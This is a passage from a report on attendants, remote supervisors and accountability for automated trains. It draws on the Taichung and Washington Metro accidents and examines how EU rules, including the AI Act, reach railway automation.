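Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation*, a summary of research by RTSC, reports that some metros keep attendants on GoA4 lines for reasons other than operating the train, such as customer service. RTSC, a transport research centre at Imperial College London, calls this "Attended GoA4". The standard definitions assume that any staff on board are needed to operate the train, as on London's Docklands Light Railway, where attendants close the doors. The summary does not give the number of Attended GoA4 lines or the cost of the attendants.

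*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* used data from 23 lines and suggested that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Wage savings are less certain because some metros may pay the remaining staff more. Lines built for unattended operation also cost more, though two metros estimated a 10% to 15% return on the investment.

Attendants use up much of that saving. If a metro runs 30 trains for 18 hours a day, one attendant per train means 3,780 hours of work a week, or about 118 employees at 32 hours each. A supervisor's desk needs four or five employees.

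Even with attendants on board, a GoA4 line gives the operator more freedom than a GoA3 line. A GoA3 train cannot run if its attendant is ill and nobody can step in, whereas a GoA4 train can leave without one unless the operator's own rules forbid it. The operator can also add a GoA4 train at short notice without first finding staff for it.

### Which tasks need a person on the spot

A control centre can see, speak and send commands, but it cannot touch anything. The table divides five common situations accordingly.

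| Situation | What the control centre can do | What needs a person at the train |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation between stations | Stop other trains, cut the power, authorise entry to the track | Lead passengers out and check that nobody is left in or under the train |
| Jammed door | Hold the train and order another closing attempt | Remove the obstruction, or lock the door by hand |
| Passenger in distress | Watch, talk over the intercom, arrange help at the next station | Give first aid, calm people, protect someone from an attacker |
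| Possible damage after an impact | Read fault messages and camera pictures | Look underneath the train and along the track |
| Failed automation | Restart systems or drive remotely, if the data link works | Reset equipment by hand or drive from the train |

Most of the tasks in the right-hand column can wait a few minutes, so the person who does them doesn't always have to be on the train. Stations on an urban metro are often about a kilometre apart, and station staff can walk to a train between them. On a rural main line, the nearest qualified person may be an hour away. Naumann and Dreßler warn that GoA4 could cause considerable delays there whenever the remote operator cannot solve the problem. They would begin using GoA4 on short trips, such as from a parking facility to the first station.

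### The Taichung collision of 2023

The metro in Taichung, Taiwan, shows how little an attendant may be able to do in the first few seconds of an emergency. Its Green Line is a GoA4 line with 18 stations, mostly on viaducts. When it opened, the operator put an attendant on each train because local people were not used to metros. The attendants answered questions and helped prevent injuries at the doors, but driving was not part of their role. The operator regarded the role as temporary.

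On 10 May 2023, workers were dismantling a tower crane on top of a 31-storey building beside the line when its jib fell. Part of the jib landed on the track just beyond Feng-le Park station, as a southbound train was stopping there. The train then left the station and hit the fallen section, killing one passenger and injuring 14 others and the attendant. The most detailed account is the *調查報告* (investigation report) published in April 2024 by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. It drew on the transport safety board's factual report.

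| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:27:03 | The jib lands on the track; the train stops at the platform |
| 12:27:10 | The doors open; the attendant steps out and faces the rear of the train |
| 12:27:13 | A security guard on the platform turns towards the noise |
| 12:27:19 | The attendant hears the departure chime and goes back inside |
| 12:27:26 | The doors close |
| 12:27:29 | The train leaves |
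| 12:27:31 | The guard raises a hand to signal the train to stop |
| 12:27:34 | The attendant calls the control centre |
| 12:27:40 | A controller answers and asks the attendant to go ahead |
| 12:27:46 | The train hits the jib at 43.7 km/h |

The operator's procedure required attendants to watch passengers along the length of the train at each stop, so the attendant was facing away from the danger. Nothing required attendants to look at the track ahead before departure. The attendant saw the guard's raised hand but did not understand it, then went to the front and saw dust and then the jib.

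The emergency brake button at the front was on the manual driving console, under a cover that the operator kept locked so that passengers could not use it. The attendant took out a key while calling the control centre, but ran out of time to unlock the cover.

By a rough calculation that assumes steady acceleration, the train covered about 100 m before the collision. Braking at 0.9 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in time if the brakes had come on by about 12:27:41, seven seconds after the attendant's call began. The operator later left the covers closed but unlocked and trained its attendants, who can now open the cover and press the button within three seconds. An attendant who did that at 12:27:34, when the call began, would have stopped the train roughly 60 m short of the jib.

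The control centre was unlikely to stop the train in time. Its staff told investigators that they needed 10 to 20 seconds to locate a train and about 10 more to order an emergency stop, but the train hit the jib 17 seconds after it left the platform. Three of the six people on duty were at lunch. The controller covering the main line was also responsible for the depot, and had a screen set to other parts of the system.

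The falling jib had also set off 302 power alarms by the time the train stopped, most of them silent. Power to the opposite track failed and came back automatically within seven seconds, so the controllers focused on the stations' electricity supply and asked staff to check lifts and escalators. None of the alarms identified an object on the track. The train's obstacle detector was a bar at the front that applied the brakes only after hitting something.

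The guard recognised the danger before the train left but had no way to stop it. The platform's power cut-off switches were inside locked boxes or behind a locked door. Cutting the power would have held a train standing at the platform, but a moving one would have coasted on. The safety board's final report found that emergency stop buttons on the platforms might have averted the accident, according to FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024). This seems right, because the guard was reporting the obstruction by radio between about 12:27:14 and 12:27:24, which left at least five seconds to press a button within reach. Platform buttons would also work for a train with nobody on board.

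Taipei Times (2023) reported that station staff had only 15 seconds to stop the train between the guard's hand signal and the collision. But the jib had been on the track for 26 seconds before the train left, and in that time anyone who knew about it could have kept the train at the platform by blocking a door. The operator now teaches staff to do this and has adopted a standard danger signal of crossed, waving arms. Attendants also have to check the track ahead at every stop.

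The board's main findings concerned the construction site. Taipei Times (2024) lists improper crane operation and a lack of clear measures restricting construction beside the line. Keeping crane work away from running trains would have removed the danger without requiring anyone to react within seconds.

The attendant was much more useful after the collision. Although hurt, the attendant treated a bleeding passenger, reported to the control centre and moved people to the less damaged carriage. Some passengers opened a door and climbed out before anyone authorised an evacuation, and station staff persuaded them to go back. Once the control centre confirmed that the power was off, the station manager walked to the train and led the passengers out. By 12:40, 46 of them were on the platform.

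However, the jib had pushed one passenger out of a window, and she was lying under the train. The control centre told the injured attendant to inspect the damage alone, under a procedure that did not cover the space beneath the carriages. Firefighters and police also looked around without finding her. Maintenance workers found her at about 13:16, nearly 50 minutes after the collision, and she was dead by the time rescuers moved her out. The Control Yuan criticised both the procedure and the decision to leave the attendant without help. A railway that relies on an attendant for inspections needs a plan for accidents that injure the attendant.

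### An attendant who can drive and an attendant who can stop

The Taichung attendant could neither drive the train nor stop it quickly. Railways in Germany and Japan have developed roles that each add one of these abilities.

In Germany, DLR and the Technical University of Berlin developed the role of "train attendant plus" in a project on automated regional trains in Lower Saxony. This attendant is the only member of staff on a GoA3 train and has extra training. After a failure, the attendant can drive the train with a tablet computer, which proved practicable in three user tests. Naumann and Dreßler also describe ways for the attendant to work with a remote operator, who can give instructions for finding and fixing a fault.

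Having both an attendant on board and a remote operator gives the train two ways to recover. If the data link to the control centre works, the remote operator can drive while the attendant looks after passengers or checks a door. If the link fails, the attendant may still be able to move the train. During normal running, the attendant does not have to watch the line.

In Japan, the role is nearly the opposite. The transport ministry (MLIT) recognises a grade called GoA2.5, in which a member of staff who is not a driver sits in the front cab and carries out emergency stops and similar tasks. MLIT defines the grade in *第３回 鉄道における自動運転の導入・普及に関する連絡会の開催について* (2024), a notice about a meeting on automatic operation. In a summary of its earlier technical review, MLIT notes that the grade is not in the international or Japanese standards.

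JR Kyushu introduced GoA2.5 on the Kashii Line in Fukuoka in March 2024. According to Fukuoka Now, the 25 km line has 16 stations and 46 level crossings. The crossings make it far less protected than a typical driverless metro. The attendant on board does not need a driver's licence. JR Kyushu expects population decline to make drivers harder to recruit, and wants to spend less on training them.

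The company also avoided investing heavily in trackside equipment by building on an existing safety system, which locates trains with beacons spaced along the track. This earned it a special prize at the Japan Railway Awards. The citation, MLIT's *日本鉄道賞表彰選考委員会による特別賞*, suggests that the method could spread beyond cities. JTTRI (2025), a Japanese transport research institute, reports that some other operators are working towards GoA2.5 and that no Japanese underground railway has reached GoA3. A trial on Tokyo's Marunouchi Line was due to start in 2025.

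The ministry's 2022 review explains its reasoning for letting someone without a licence replace a driver on a line with 46 level crossings. *提言に対する補足資料* (平栗, 2025), a set of supplementary slides, reproduces a passage from the review. Trains need several hundred metres to stop, so a driver's eyesight alone cannot prevent collisions. Safety depends on equipment, management and people near the line following the rules. Japanese railway regulations do not legally require drivers to look for obstacles, although drivers who see one do what they can by braking and sounding the horn. The ministry concluded that automation did not require a major change in this approach.

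The argument is right about stopping distances, but an attendant who brakes late still makes a collision less severe, and at low speeds near stations may prevent it. The attendant has to be paying attention, however, and the job involves the same long periods of watching that make GoA2 tiring for drivers. The Kashii Line's frequent stops probably help attendants stay alert. Attendants without a licence presumably cannot take over if the automation fails, so the railway has to send a driver or provide another way of moving the train.

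In both countries, on-board staff must be trained for the equipment they can reach. A Kashii Line attendant sits beside the brake. The driverless train that ran backwards in Yokohama hit the buffer stop about eight seconds after it started, so an attendant in one of its carriages would have needed a brake control close by, and permission to use it without calling anyone first, to stop it in time.

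### What passengers say they would accept

Passengers' preferences are another reason to keep staff on trains. In the European survey that Julia Lo and colleagues published in March 2026, 519 people read descriptions of four grades and chose the one they would find most acceptable for their own travel. GoA3 was chosen by 47%, GoA2 by 36%, GoA1 by 10% and GoA4 by 7%.

The survey question does not support the conclusion that only 7% accept fully unattended trains (GoA4), because someone who likes GoA3 best may also be willing to ride on a GoA4 train. In another question, 35% preferred a human-operated train, 12% preferred an autonomous one and 53% had no preference, so most respondents were not refusing to travel without a driver.

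The survey also cannot explain why so many people preferred GoA3 to GoA4, which is the difference that matters for attendants, because the analysis grouped people who chose either of those grades and compared them with those who chose GoA1 or GoA2. In that comparison, people who attached more importance to staff on board were less likely to choose GoA3 or GoA4, with an odds ratio of 0.59 for each point on the scale. General unease about autonomous trains and worries about cyberattacks had weaker effects in the same direction.

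In earlier studies, passengers feared that on a GoA4 train they would be alone if somebody attacked them or fell ill, and they did not trust remote staff to help. In one study, 60% wanted a visible driver's cab even on a train that did not need one. These answers suggest that staff are valuable partly because they reassure passengers. Good remote help might provide some of that reassurance, since people who accepted alternatives to onboard staff were also more likely to support autonomous trains. Robots that talk to passengers were the least popular alternative.

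The sample does not represent European passengers well. It combined volunteers from social media with members of a commercial panel, who received €1.50 each. Almost half the respondents lived in southern Europe and only 8% in northern Europe. Men made up 61% of the sample, and the average age was 37. About 44% took a train less than once a month or had not used one in the past year. The differences between grades are too large to be due to chance alone, but a more representative sample could give noticeably different percentages.

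People's stated preferences about an unfamiliar service may also differ from the choices they make once it arrives. Only about 37% of respondents had used any form of autonomous transport, and several earlier studies found more support among people who had. Passengers who say they prefer an attendant might still choose an unattended train that comes every three minutes over an attended one that comes every ten, but the survey did not ask them to make that choice. Respondents rated longer operating hours and more frequent trains as the most important benefits of automation, and high staffing costs could make both harder to provide.

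Passengers' representatives also want people to remain part of the service. *R2DATO Round Table*, the European Passengers' Federation's account of a June 2026 discussion, lists the continuing importance of onboard staff among the challenges for automated trains.

### Weighing delay and safety against wages

The invented metro with 30 trains illustrates when attendants reduce delays enough to justify their cost. Each train needs help once every 20 hours, which makes 189 calls a week. Suppose one call in 50 needs a person at the train, or about four a week. An attendant gets the train moving in 10 minutes, while staff from a depot take 30. With 800 passengers on board, not having an attendant adds 267 passenger-hours of delay per incident.

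Passengers therefore lose about 1,070 hours to four incidents a week, compared with 3,780 hours of attendants' work. If the metro values an hour of passengers' time the same as an hour of wages, preventing these delays is not enough on its own to justify attendants. But if each stopped train also holds up five equally full trains behind it, the loss rises to about 6,400 hours, which easily justifies them. The result depends mainly on how busy the line is and how often trains need someone on the spot.

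A cheaper option is to have six roving staff at stations along the line, which would take 756 staff hours a week, a fifth of the attendants' total. If they got a stopped train moving within 15 minutes, they would save passengers three-quarters as much time as attendants would. On a dense metro this is probably the better way to reduce delays, and the same staff could help people at stations between incidents. They would do less than attendants for passengers who feel unsafe in a carriage late at night.

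The effect on safety is harder to estimate. Serious accidents are too rare for a comparison of a few lines to show whether attendants prevent deaths. Taichung is only one case, but it suggests some spending priorities. Platform stop buttons and control of nearby building work protect every train at the station, whereas an attendant protects only the train they are on. Attendants are more valuable in a fire or an evacuation, especially in a long tunnel, where station staff need time to arrive.

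The costs and benefits are different for a regional train that already carries a conductor. The railway pays mainly for extra training and a tablet, and avoids some long waits for a technician or driver. On a single-track line, where one failed train can stop traffic in both directions, avoiding even a few such waits a year could justify the expense.

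## Who may intervene and who is accountable

A person who could prevent an accident also needs permission to act. In Washington in January 1996, a driver and a controller both knew that a train was travelling unusually fast on slippery rails. They left it in automatic mode, partly because of a rule introduced seven weeks earlier.

### A ban on manual driving

For most of the first 20 years of Washington's Metro, drivers took over from automatic train operation (ATO) in rain and snow. The rule book required this and limited them to 25 mph (40 km/h) when entering stations. They also drove manually for part of one day a week to stay in practice, and on the first trip each morning in case night workers had left tools on the track.

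In mid-November 1995 many trains developed flat spots on their wheels. Some evidence suggested that manual driving was the cause, and on 17 November engineers began planning tests to find out. According to NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), the control centre's superintendent did not wait for the results and issued a notice that day forbidding controllers to allow manual driving except in an emergency. In bad weather, controllers were to send trains lower speed settings instead. A memorandum three days later also ended the weekly practice of manual driving.

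The ban did not achieve its purpose. Metro recorded 82 wheel flats in the six weeks before it and 92 in the six weeks after. Station overruns rose from 14 in the first 17 days of November to 49 in the last 13 days, although less than half as much rain fell in the second period. Managers regarded overruns as an inconvenience to passengers, and apparently nobody examined the figures.

Changing the rule book required a formal order, and the safety office had to agree if the change affected safety. The notice bypassed this procedure. The decision came from people close to the deputy general manager for operations, and only that manager or other executives could reconsider it. The general manager, the head of safety and an instructor who trained drivers did not know about the decision in advance. Drivers knew they needed permission to change to manual mode, but did not know that controllers had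 orders to refuse it.

### Shady Grove, 6 January 1996

Snow began soon after 9 pm, and after 10 pm trains started sliding past platforms. One of the two Red Line controllers reported asking the superintendent several times to allow manual driving and being refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he or she would have refused them because of instructions from superiors.

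Train T-111, a four-car train carrying two passengers, overran Twinbrook station by its full length and then Rockville by one car. At Rockville the controller told the driver to open the doors of the other three cars. Because the front car was beyond the station's track circuit, the train lost its 59 mph (95 km/h) setting when it left, and the system defaulted to 75 mph (121 km/h), the highest speed that automatic train protection (ATP) allowed on that stretch.

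At 10:35:30 pm the driver radioed that the display showed 75 mph. The controller explained why and told the driver to stay in automatic mode. About a minute later the driver reported that the train had reached 75 mph, and the controller acknowledged this. At 10:37:05 the controller asked whether the speed had dropped, and the driver said it was down to 35 mph. The driver was probably reading the commanded speed, because the train was still going faster than 50 mph. It ran through Shady Grove, the last station on the line, and hit an empty standby train about 143 m beyond the platform. The driver died, and the passengers were unhurt.

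In the radio exchanges that the NTSB describes, the driver never asked for manual control. A rule allowed drivers to stop for safety whatever the control centre said. But this driver had only two months' experience, had probably never driven faster than about 60 mph, and would have had to disobey an instruction. The controller had seen no emergency that justified intervening, which would have put the controller's "job on the line".

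Manual mode alone would not have prevented the collision. In a test on artificially slippery rails, a driver applied full manual braking from 74 mph at the point where ATO normally begins to brake. The train took 1,076 m to stop, and the standby train had been only 1,043 m away. A lower speed would have made more difference. The accident train would have needed about 780 m to stop from 59 mph at its average deceleration of roughly 0.45 metres per second squared, and it had 860 m to its proper stopping place. The driver could not choose a lower speed in automatic mode, so the remedy was to stop and continue slowly in manual mode. More than 90 seconds passed between the driver's first report of 75 mph and the controller's last question, which was enough time to do this.

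The NTSB attributed the accident to Metro's management and board. They had made automatic driving standard in all weather without understanding the limits of the control system, and not let staff use their own judgement. They had also failed to enforce a ban on parking standby trains on the track used by arriving trains.

### Union Station, 28 March 2025

In a more recent case, by contrast, the driver took control without asking. WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement At or Near Shady Grove Station and Union Station* (2026) includes Metro's investigation. A Red Line train was approaching Union Station under ATO, several minutes ahead of schedule. The controller, working alone during a colleague's break, tried to radio the driver to slow the train. When the driver did not respond, the controller cancelled a signal setting, which removed the train's speed commands and made it stop.

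A driver whose train has no speed commands must call the control centre and get permission before moving. Another rule forbids drivers to leave automatic mode between stations without permission. Eleven seconds after the train stopped, the driver switched to manual and then selected stop-and-proceed mode, which releases the brakes. The train moved 203 m before its speed commands returned. The driver knew the rules but was impatient with the busy radio channel, and had not checked whether another train was ahead.

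Nobody was hurt. Metro named operator error as the probable cause and responded with refresher training for the driver and a video campaign. Neither measure concerned the controller, who had cancelled the signal setting. This was not standard practice, and the controller had no training in the alternatives the software offered, such as holding a train at a platform with its doors open. The driver was at fault for moving the train, but the railway could also have removed the reason for stopping it between stations.

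### Discretion to stop and permission to move

There is a good case for requiring the control centre's permission to change mode. A driver in a tunnel cannot see whether another train is standing round the next curve, while a controller usually has a display of the whole line. Manual driving can also remove protection, as stop-and-proceed did at Union Station. In 1982 a manually driven Metro train took a wrong route at a junction and derailed. It struck a wall as a supervisor tried to move it back, and three passengers died. In response, the NTSB asked Metro to enforce the rule that only the control centre could authorise a change of mode. In its 1996 report, the NTSB accepted that people had caused most of Metro's accidents and incidents.

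The case for discretion is that rule-writers cannot foresee every situation staff will face. The managers who banned manual driving were not watching as trains repeatedly slid past the platform at Shady Grove. Permission also depends on someone being available to give it. Three days before the Union Station event, according to WMSC's summary, a driver leaving the yard at Shady Grove called the terminal supervisor twice, but none was on duty. The driver passed a signal without permission and moved towards a platform where another train was standing. The yard's instruction to "contact" did not specify whom, and no comprehensive rule covered an unstaffed terminal.

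The NTSB drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that organisations running complex technology need central control but must sometimes let staff act independently. A railway can have both if anyone may stop a train but only an authorised person may let it move with less protection than usual. Stopping leaves ATP in place and usually gives people time to talk. The controllers at Shady Grove needed the confidence to order a stop, whereas the driver at Union Station wrongly assumed the authority to move.

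Metro's rules after the 1996 collision came close to this division. Metro reminded drivers to stop if anyone, regardless of rank, told them to do something unsafe. In bad weather, a driver whose speed setting exceeded 49 mph had to call the control centre at once, and stop if nobody answered. Controllers who answered had to stop the train and have the driver continue manually to the next station.

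A written right to stop is not enough, because the driver at Shady Grove already had one. Staff also need to know that managers will support them if a stop turns out to have been unnecessary. Some situations, such as smoke on a train in a tunnel, need a further exception.

### Matching responsibility to control

In the European Union Agency for Railways paper, Brandenburger gives safety and staff acceptance of the new jobs as reasons for keeping a person's actions and responsibility together. The paper also says that the law currently calls for human supervision of railways, and that this will probably be negotiable only once people and automation working together have proved equally safe. Until then, a railway may employ a supervisor mainly to satisfy the law, which could produce the mismatch between actions and responsibility that Brandenburger warns about.

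Suppose the law makes a remote supervisor responsible for the safety of twenty trains. One of them hits an obstacle 17 seconds after leaving a platform, as a train did in Taichung, where controllers needed longer than that to order a stop. Even an excellent supervisor would probably have been too late, so the company should be accountable for relying on a supervisor to prevent the collision. The supervisor can still be accountable for lesser failures, such as ignoring an alarm.

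More time does not help if the information is wrong, as at Fort Totten, where the control system showed an occupied track as clear. A person is therefore responsible only if they have adequate information, enough time, and authority that they know about and can use. The table compares four people in these respects.

| Person | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, Shady Grove, 1996 | Knew the speed and the earlier overruns, but not that the brakes could not stop the train in time | More than 90 seconds | Could stop, but against an instruction |
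| Controller, Shady Grove, 1996 | Knew the same, and that a standby train was beyond the platform | More than 90 seconds | Could declare an emergency, but had been told that 75 mph was not one |
| Controller, Taichung, 2023 | Had hundreds of power alarms, none identifying an obstacle | 17 seconds after departure | Could order a stop |
| Driver, Union Station, 2025 | Knew that the train had no speed commands and that moving needed permission | No deadline | Could wait and call, but not move |

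Only the driver at Union Station clearly had everything needed to make the right decision. The controller at Shady Grove is harder to judge, because a more experienced or bolder person might have stopped the train. It is reasonable to expect a controller to question a plainly dangerous order, but less reasonable to design a safety system that relies on the controller disobeying it.

A railway can match responsibility to control either by giving the supervisor better information and more power or by moving the responsibility to the company. The second option is cheaper and often fairer, but it makes the train safer only if the company then changes something.

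### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, named the mismatch in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its owner. The examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where people shared control with automation but accounts of what went wrong concentrated on the operators' mistakes.

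After the Shady Grove collision, Metro's deputy general manager for operations told the NTSB that running at 75 mph was "a bad decision" and asked how the driver and the control centre could have thought it normal. But the superintendent had previously asked whether to stop a train running at 75 mph and had been told to let it continue.

Experimental evidence gives Elish's idea some support. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car both made mistakes in a hypothetical crash, people blamed the human more. The participants were members of the public judging short descriptions of road accidents. Professional investigators may judge differently, as the NTSB did when it held Metro's management and board responsible. A thorough, independent investigation can therefore reduce the risk of a crumple zone.

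Another reply is that the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. If a railway blamed the system for every error around automation, it could not distinguish the driver at Union Station from the one at Shady Grove, and drivers would have less reason to follow the rules. Elish's argument does not require blaming the system for every error, since it concerns people who had limited control. But Elish does not specify how much control a person must have to deserve blame, which is usually what people dispute after an accident.

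The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a partial answer in 2018. They argued that a system is under "meaningful human control" only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, in its design or operation, who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person does not have to be the one at the controls. At Shady Grove, the system's behaviour can be traced to senior managers, who had the power to decide but did not understand the system.

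### What each organisation owes

The NTSB found that T-111's brakes had worked as specified. The signalling kept trains safely apart only if they could brake from 75 mph at 0.74 m/s² or more. The specification for the wheel-slide control equipment accepted 0.39 m/s² on very slippery rails. The brakes and the signalling each met their own requirements, but those requirements were incompatible. Manual driving in bad weather had hidden the mismatch for most of Metro's history.

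Metro owned both the trains and the track, so one organisation could have compared the two documents. On a European main line, the train company and the infrastructure manager would have to do it together. The EU's Railway Safety Directive of 2016 makes each responsible for its own part of the system and requires them to cooperate in controlling shared risks. The table sets out the usual division of duties and the corresponding events at Shady Grove.

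| Party | Main duty | At Shady Grove |
|---|---|---|
| Train operator | Assess the risks of its service, and train and equip its staff | Metro banned manual driving without a proper assessment |
| Infrastructure manager | Keep the track and signalling safe, and share their limits | Also Metro, whose signalling assumed better brakes than the trains had |
| Supplier | Deliver equipment that meets its requirements, and state the conditions for using it safely | The wheel-slide equipment met Metro's specification |
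| Controller | Take reasonable care, follow the rules and report hazards | Controllers obeyed the ban and told the driver to stay in automatic mode |
| Regulator | Check that the organisations control their risks, and enforce the law | No state agency yet had this role under the new federal rule |

The federal rule requiring states to oversee such railways took effect on 26 January 1996, twenty days after the collision. Until then, the transit industry's association had audited Metro periodically. A 1993 audit found most essential elements of Metro's safety programme effectively in place.

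An individual's legal duty is narrower than a company's. In Britain, for example, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and others. A court would have to consider what was reasonable given the controller's training, workload and information. The company cannot meet its own duty by stating in a job description that the supervisor must monitor all trains.

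Suppliers may face more claims as software takes over tasks from staff. A revised EU product liability directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A passenger injured by defective obstacle-detection software could then rely on it without proving that the supplier was negligent. The train operator would still have a duty to check that the software suits the line.

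When control moves between people, each party's responsibility also depends on an exact record of who had it. Funke and colleagues list separate functions for managing user profiles, validating a request for control, and granting or refusing it. If the system logs these steps with reliable times, investigators can tell whether the remote driver had accepted control of the train before something went wrong. The log should also show what information the driver received, because someone can formally have control before they understand the situation.

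### "At least as good" as people

The Office of Rail and Road's general standard for unattended passenger trains in Britain is that the digital system as a whole must be at least as good for passengers and staff as a system with human drivers and signallers. The regulator also expects each technical system that replaces a human function to perform at least as safely as people did.

The two requirements can lead to different results. Suppose automation prevents ten speeding accidents but causes one accident because it cannot detect the sound of damaged track. It meets the first requirement because the railway as a whole is safer, but it may fail the second because a driver would have noticed the damage. The regulator wants other means of catching what drivers notice incidentally, so an operator could not simply make up for a weakness in this area with better speed control.

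The comparison also needs a human baseline, which the regulator does not quantify. Drivers differ, and even a good driver is less attentive after hours of watching ATO. An ideal driver would be a higher standard than today's railway meets, but an average that includes tired drivers on badly designed shifts might be too low.

Before a line opens, a railway can rarely show that automation is as safe as human operation by counting accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that human error causes one fatal accident in every 10 million train-hours. To show with 95% confidence that automation is no worse, the railway would need about 30 million train-hours without a fatal accident. A metro running 30 trains for 18 hours a day would take about 150 years to reach that total. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from analysing failures, testing components, and recording more frequent, less serious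 events.

The Office of Rail and Road says that British railway safety and general workplace regulations require anyone planning GoA2 or higher to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. The assessment must consider how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone fulfils each basic function of running a train. It should also cover the boundary where a train passes from a GoA4 area to one with a lower grade, since somebody must be ready to take responsibility there.

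"At least as good" is a standard for results and does not determine who is accountable. A railway could meet that standard and still blame the wrong person after an accident.

### How the EU's AI rules reach trains

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act is the most explicit legal requirement for human oversight that might affect automated trains, although the Act does not apply it directly to main-line trains. The article requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it safely.

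Railways are among the sectors with their own safety laws that are listed in Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in these sectors. These articles cover classification, testing, changes to other laws and some general provisions. One of them amends the rail interoperability directive to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes technical rules for railways that concern AI safety components.

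The Act's human oversight requirements therefore apply to main-line trains only when the Commission writes them into railway rules. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, say, without giving a date, that the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

Railway rules must take into account Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which set requirements for the design of the system. They do not have to take into account Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the AI Act, a train could therefore have a well-designed stop button but a supervisor without the authority to press it. Railway safety law would have to close this gap in accountability through the operator's general duty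 to manage its risks.

Much of today's automation probably falls outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Conventional ATP is unlikely to qualify because it follows rules that engineers have written in full. The image-recognition model on the Dutch GoA4 train almost certainly would qualify.

The 2026 amendments also clarified which AI systems count as safety components. According to the European Union's recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience. Software that spots people on the track would count, while software that saves energy by coasting probably would not. ATO is less clear because it is meant to drive the train, while ATP keeps it safe. But the definition in Osborne Clarke's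 text also includes components whose failure endangers people, so calling a product "automation" may not be enough to exclude it.

Member states may now also allow tests of high-risk AI in real conditions in the Section B sectors, if they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendments moved machinery into Section B, so it now receives the same treatment as railways.

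The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Leaseurope (2026), a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 14 still has to be applied to trains through railway rules, so the second date is not in itself a deadline for train builders to comply with that article.

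Metros appear to be outside this route. The interoperability directive excludes metros and trams, so technical rules made under it do not cover them. The Act separately lists high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, including road traffic and utilities but not railways. A metro might still use AI that the Act covers for another reason, such as recruitment software. But human oversight of driving and obstacle detection seems to depend on national safety law, even though most unattended trains run on metros.

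### Operating rules and licences for remote drivers

Europe's common operating rules for main lines are written for trains with a driver on board. They require that the driver can see signals and that onboard equipment stops the train if the driver does not respond. A remote driver can meet the purpose of these rules with cameras and a button at the desk, if both work better than they did in the Dutch trial. A railway that removes the cab driver needs rules for what the remote driver must be able to see and what happens if the link fails.

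The EU's 2007 Train Drivers Directive requires main-line drivers to hold a licence and a certificate. A national authority issues the licence, which covers general matters such as health and basic knowledge. The driver's employer issues the certificate, which covers particular types of train and particular lines. Member states may exempt people who drive only on metros or trams.

The directive defines a driver as someone able and authorised to drive trains "in an autonomous, responsible and safe manner". This definition sets no location for the driver, so it can plausibly include a person at a desk. But the directive as adopted has no separate category for remote driving. An ordinary licence and certificate would not show that someone can judge distance on a screen or recognise a failing data link. Even the qualified drivers in the Dutch trial had trouble judging distance. The simplest interim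 arrangement would be to require a certificate for the remote desk in addition to the ordinary qualifications.

Licensing rules are harder to apply to a remote supervisor who never drives. Deciding whether a train may restart can be as important for safety as driving it, but the supervisor does not operate the controls and so may not need a driver's licence. A national authority could require the employer to test the supervisor's competence under the employer's safety management system. If the supervisor is also allowed to take over the controls, the employer should ensure they hold a driver's qualifications before an emergency arises.
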